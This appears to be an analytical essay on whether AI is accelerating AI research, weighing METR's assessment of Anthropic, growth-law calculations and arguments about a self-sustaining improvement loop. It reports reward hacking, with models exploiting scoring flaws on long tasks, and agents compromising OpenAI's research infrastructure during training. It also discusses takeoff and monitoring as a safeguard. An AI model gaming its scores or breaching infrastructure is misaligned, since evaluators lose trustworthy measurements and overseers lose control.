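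METR's time horizons give a stronger impression of acceleration. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Understanding AI lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Over those three intervals, the doubling time fell from about 6.3 months to 3.7 months and then to 3 months.

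The last of these figures, a 12-hour horizon, is very uncertain. METR gave a range of 5 to 61 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months if the true horizon was 5 hours, which would mean progress had slowed, and about six weeks if it was 61 hours. METR also found that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16 percent of apparent successes were illegitimate, for example because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. The series therefore doesn't show whether progress accelerated in early 2026.

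Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses it when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold.

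METR staff then spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the rate it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

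Much of the public evidence consists of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 they have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

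Unreleased models account for some of the difference between METR's finding and the steady public trend. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, which excluded the newest models. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The newest models make that interpretation harder to defend, though they add only three data points.

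METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says it could also be wrong because the index concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, it notes that some growth rates may have risen further in recent months and that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

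The conclusion surprised people who had expected much less. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and they still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. I would be wary of treating the factor of 2 as a measurement, but a factor well above 1 now seems more likely at Anthropic than no acceleration.

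Anthropic has since changed its assessment. In a filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A day earlier, it had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. METR also thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already met the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

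### How near this is to the crossover

METR's two estimates can be used to roughly calculate AI's share of the optimization power behind Anthropic's progress. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI, progress would be 1.2 times its old rate, which is 40 percent slower than it is now. Assuming that the pace of progress is proportional to optimization power, AI supplies 40 percent of that power. The table repeats the calculation for the other speeds that METR considers plausible.

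| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Pace without AI | Share of present pace that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 18% |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 40% |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 53% |

So the crossover falls inside METR's range, towards the top. The answer based on OpenAI's survey, around a fifth, is close to the bottom.

But this method measures only how much progress would be lost without the AI. Without the people, Anthropic would lose nearly all its progress, because AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting them. The two losses add up to far more than 100 percent. Bostrom's equation adds the contributions of the system and its human developers, which doesn't work well when each depends on the other. An AI could account for more than half of the pace of research, and so pass the crossover on the measure in the table, but still be unable to continue without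 its developers. In that case, people would still help set the speed of the feedback loop.

### What a doubled pace would require

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress means AI has made researchers far more than twice as productive. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each had been contributing half and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, or 2.5 times as fast if they had been contributing two-thirds. Because some of the acceleration may have other causes, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

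Discovering algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, so making discoveries two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research has already used up some of the easy discoveries.

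That is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's employees reported, and Cotra finds the agreement striking. I think the agreement is weaker support than it seems. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats the employees' answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. The calculation is also sensitive to the weight given to labour. If that weight is one-third instead of a half, the required gain is the cube of the speed-up, so the range becomes 8 to 27 before allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make.

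Cotra's point about easy discoveries matters more for whether the acceleration could last. If λ and β both equal 1 in the growth law, so that r is 1, software efficiency triples each year when research effort triples each year. If AI suddenly doubled research effort and then had no further effect, progress would at first be twice as fast, but the easier discoveries would run out sooner and the pace would gradually return to its old rate. The software would still be better than it would have been without AI.

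To keep progress at twice the old rate, AI's contribution has to keep growing. Software efficiency would rise ninefold a year, so research effort would have to rise ninefold a year too. If people and computers still supply a threefold increase, AI has to supply the remaining factor of three. The amount by which AI multiplies research effort would then have to rise from two to six over the first year.

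A higher r reduces the increase in effort that AI would have to provide. With r at 2 and λ still at 1, AI would have to multiply effort by about 3.5 after a year rather than by six, because efficiency rises with the square of cumulative research. With either value of r, a year of doubled progress would be evidence that AI's contribution was growing, if AI had caused most of it from the start. METR thinks other causes played a large part at the start, so the record that could show this growth is much shorter.

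Self-sustaining acceleration would also require the percentage growth rate to keep rising, rather than double and stay constant. Cotra writes in her subtitle that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's finding doesn't show whether it will, because a single change in slope could reflect a one-time gain, a lasting move to a faster rate or the start of a compounding process. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion and changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during its work.

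### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and expects it to do so autonomously at some point. He claims the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to produce runaway improvement. He expects rapid progress with diminishing returns unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives a gap of about the same size. After the correction for labour's share, each point on the capabilities index adds about 3 percent to research effort, a fifth of the 15 percent required.

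METR's report, published after Naam's essay, contains higher figures. Anthropic's employees reported twice as large a gain with the latest internal model as with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If we take those answers at face value and assume that the newer model scores ten points higher on the index, labour productivity rises about 7 percent per point. Research effort rises about 2.3 percent per point, which is still less than a sixth of the increase needed.

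The gap closes under other assumptions, though. If the models are only five points apart and labour has a weight of one-half, research effort rises about 7 percent per point. If software efficiency is also improving tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold falls to about 7 percent too, and the loop is just strong enough to sustain itself. This requires three favourable assumptions and a self-reported productivity gain that is probably exaggerated, so I think Naam is more likely than not to be right that the loop is still too weak. I am much less confident in his factor of five to ten.

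Naam also cites OpenAI's data on real research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, agents succeeded without help on only 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He compares this with METR's coding tasks, where Claude Mythos Preview is estimated to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about three hours. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

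He is right that benchmarks overstate the models' abilities, but the 15-minute horizon depends on requiring an 80 percent success rate. By October, OpenAI's agents were succeeding on nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so at a 50 percent success rate their horizon was measured in hours. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful to a researcher if failures are easy to notice and the agent can try again, but it would be of little use for work in which nobody notices a mistake until an expensive training run has finished.

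He also argues that autonomous self-improvement would require AI to complete many research tasks in sequence over weeks or months. If an agent had the same independent chance of failure in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success. OpenAI's 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours would then fall to 21 percent on tasks twice as long, but the actual rate was 35 percent. So longer tasks are less of an obstacle than this calculation suggests, perhaps because agents correct some of their own mistakes or because researchers give them only the more suitable long tasks. Neither rate is strong evidence about projects lasting a month.

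The feedback loop of AI improving AI could strengthen before agents can work alone for a month, because agents add to optimization power whenever they make a human researcher more productive. Full autonomy would matter for a takeoff because people would no longer limit the speed of each round of improvement.

### Deliberate restraint

Bostrom expects optimization power to rise as a system approaches and passes the crossover, unless people act to prevent it. Some AI developers did so in 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its agents during training after discovering that the agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training soon resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. OpenAI added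 further restrictions in August. Anthropic also paused some training that year.

Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, and the pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. Even if the pause had stopped all research, a company working at twice its old pace would have lost only the progress it used to make in a month. An interruption this short lowers optimization power only briefly. It could matter much more in a takeoff lasting weeks, but only if the developers noticed in time to stop.

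A change in what people work on could last longer. The time OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved from other work. Work on making a system safe counts towards Bostrom's optimization power only if it also makes the system more capable. But at the same time, agents took on more of the remaining research. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at OpenAI's list prices, rose by 62 percent from September to October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

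When OpenAI announced its progress towards self-improving AI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. METR was working inside Anthropic at the time and found that the company's progress had doubled. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not. A company that slows down alone reduces its own contribution to optimization power, but it may lose its lead to competitors who carry on.

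Secrecy may also slow the industry as a whole. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He acknowledged that the information was also commercially sensitive. In Bostrom's terms, the redactions withhold effort that one project could contribute to the others, but they don't slow Anthropic itself.

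So far, restraint has affected how the companies work more than how much they do, and Anthropic's acceleration threshold follows the same pattern. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development by the time it crosses the threshold. These precautions might slow research a little, but they are meant to make continued progress safer.
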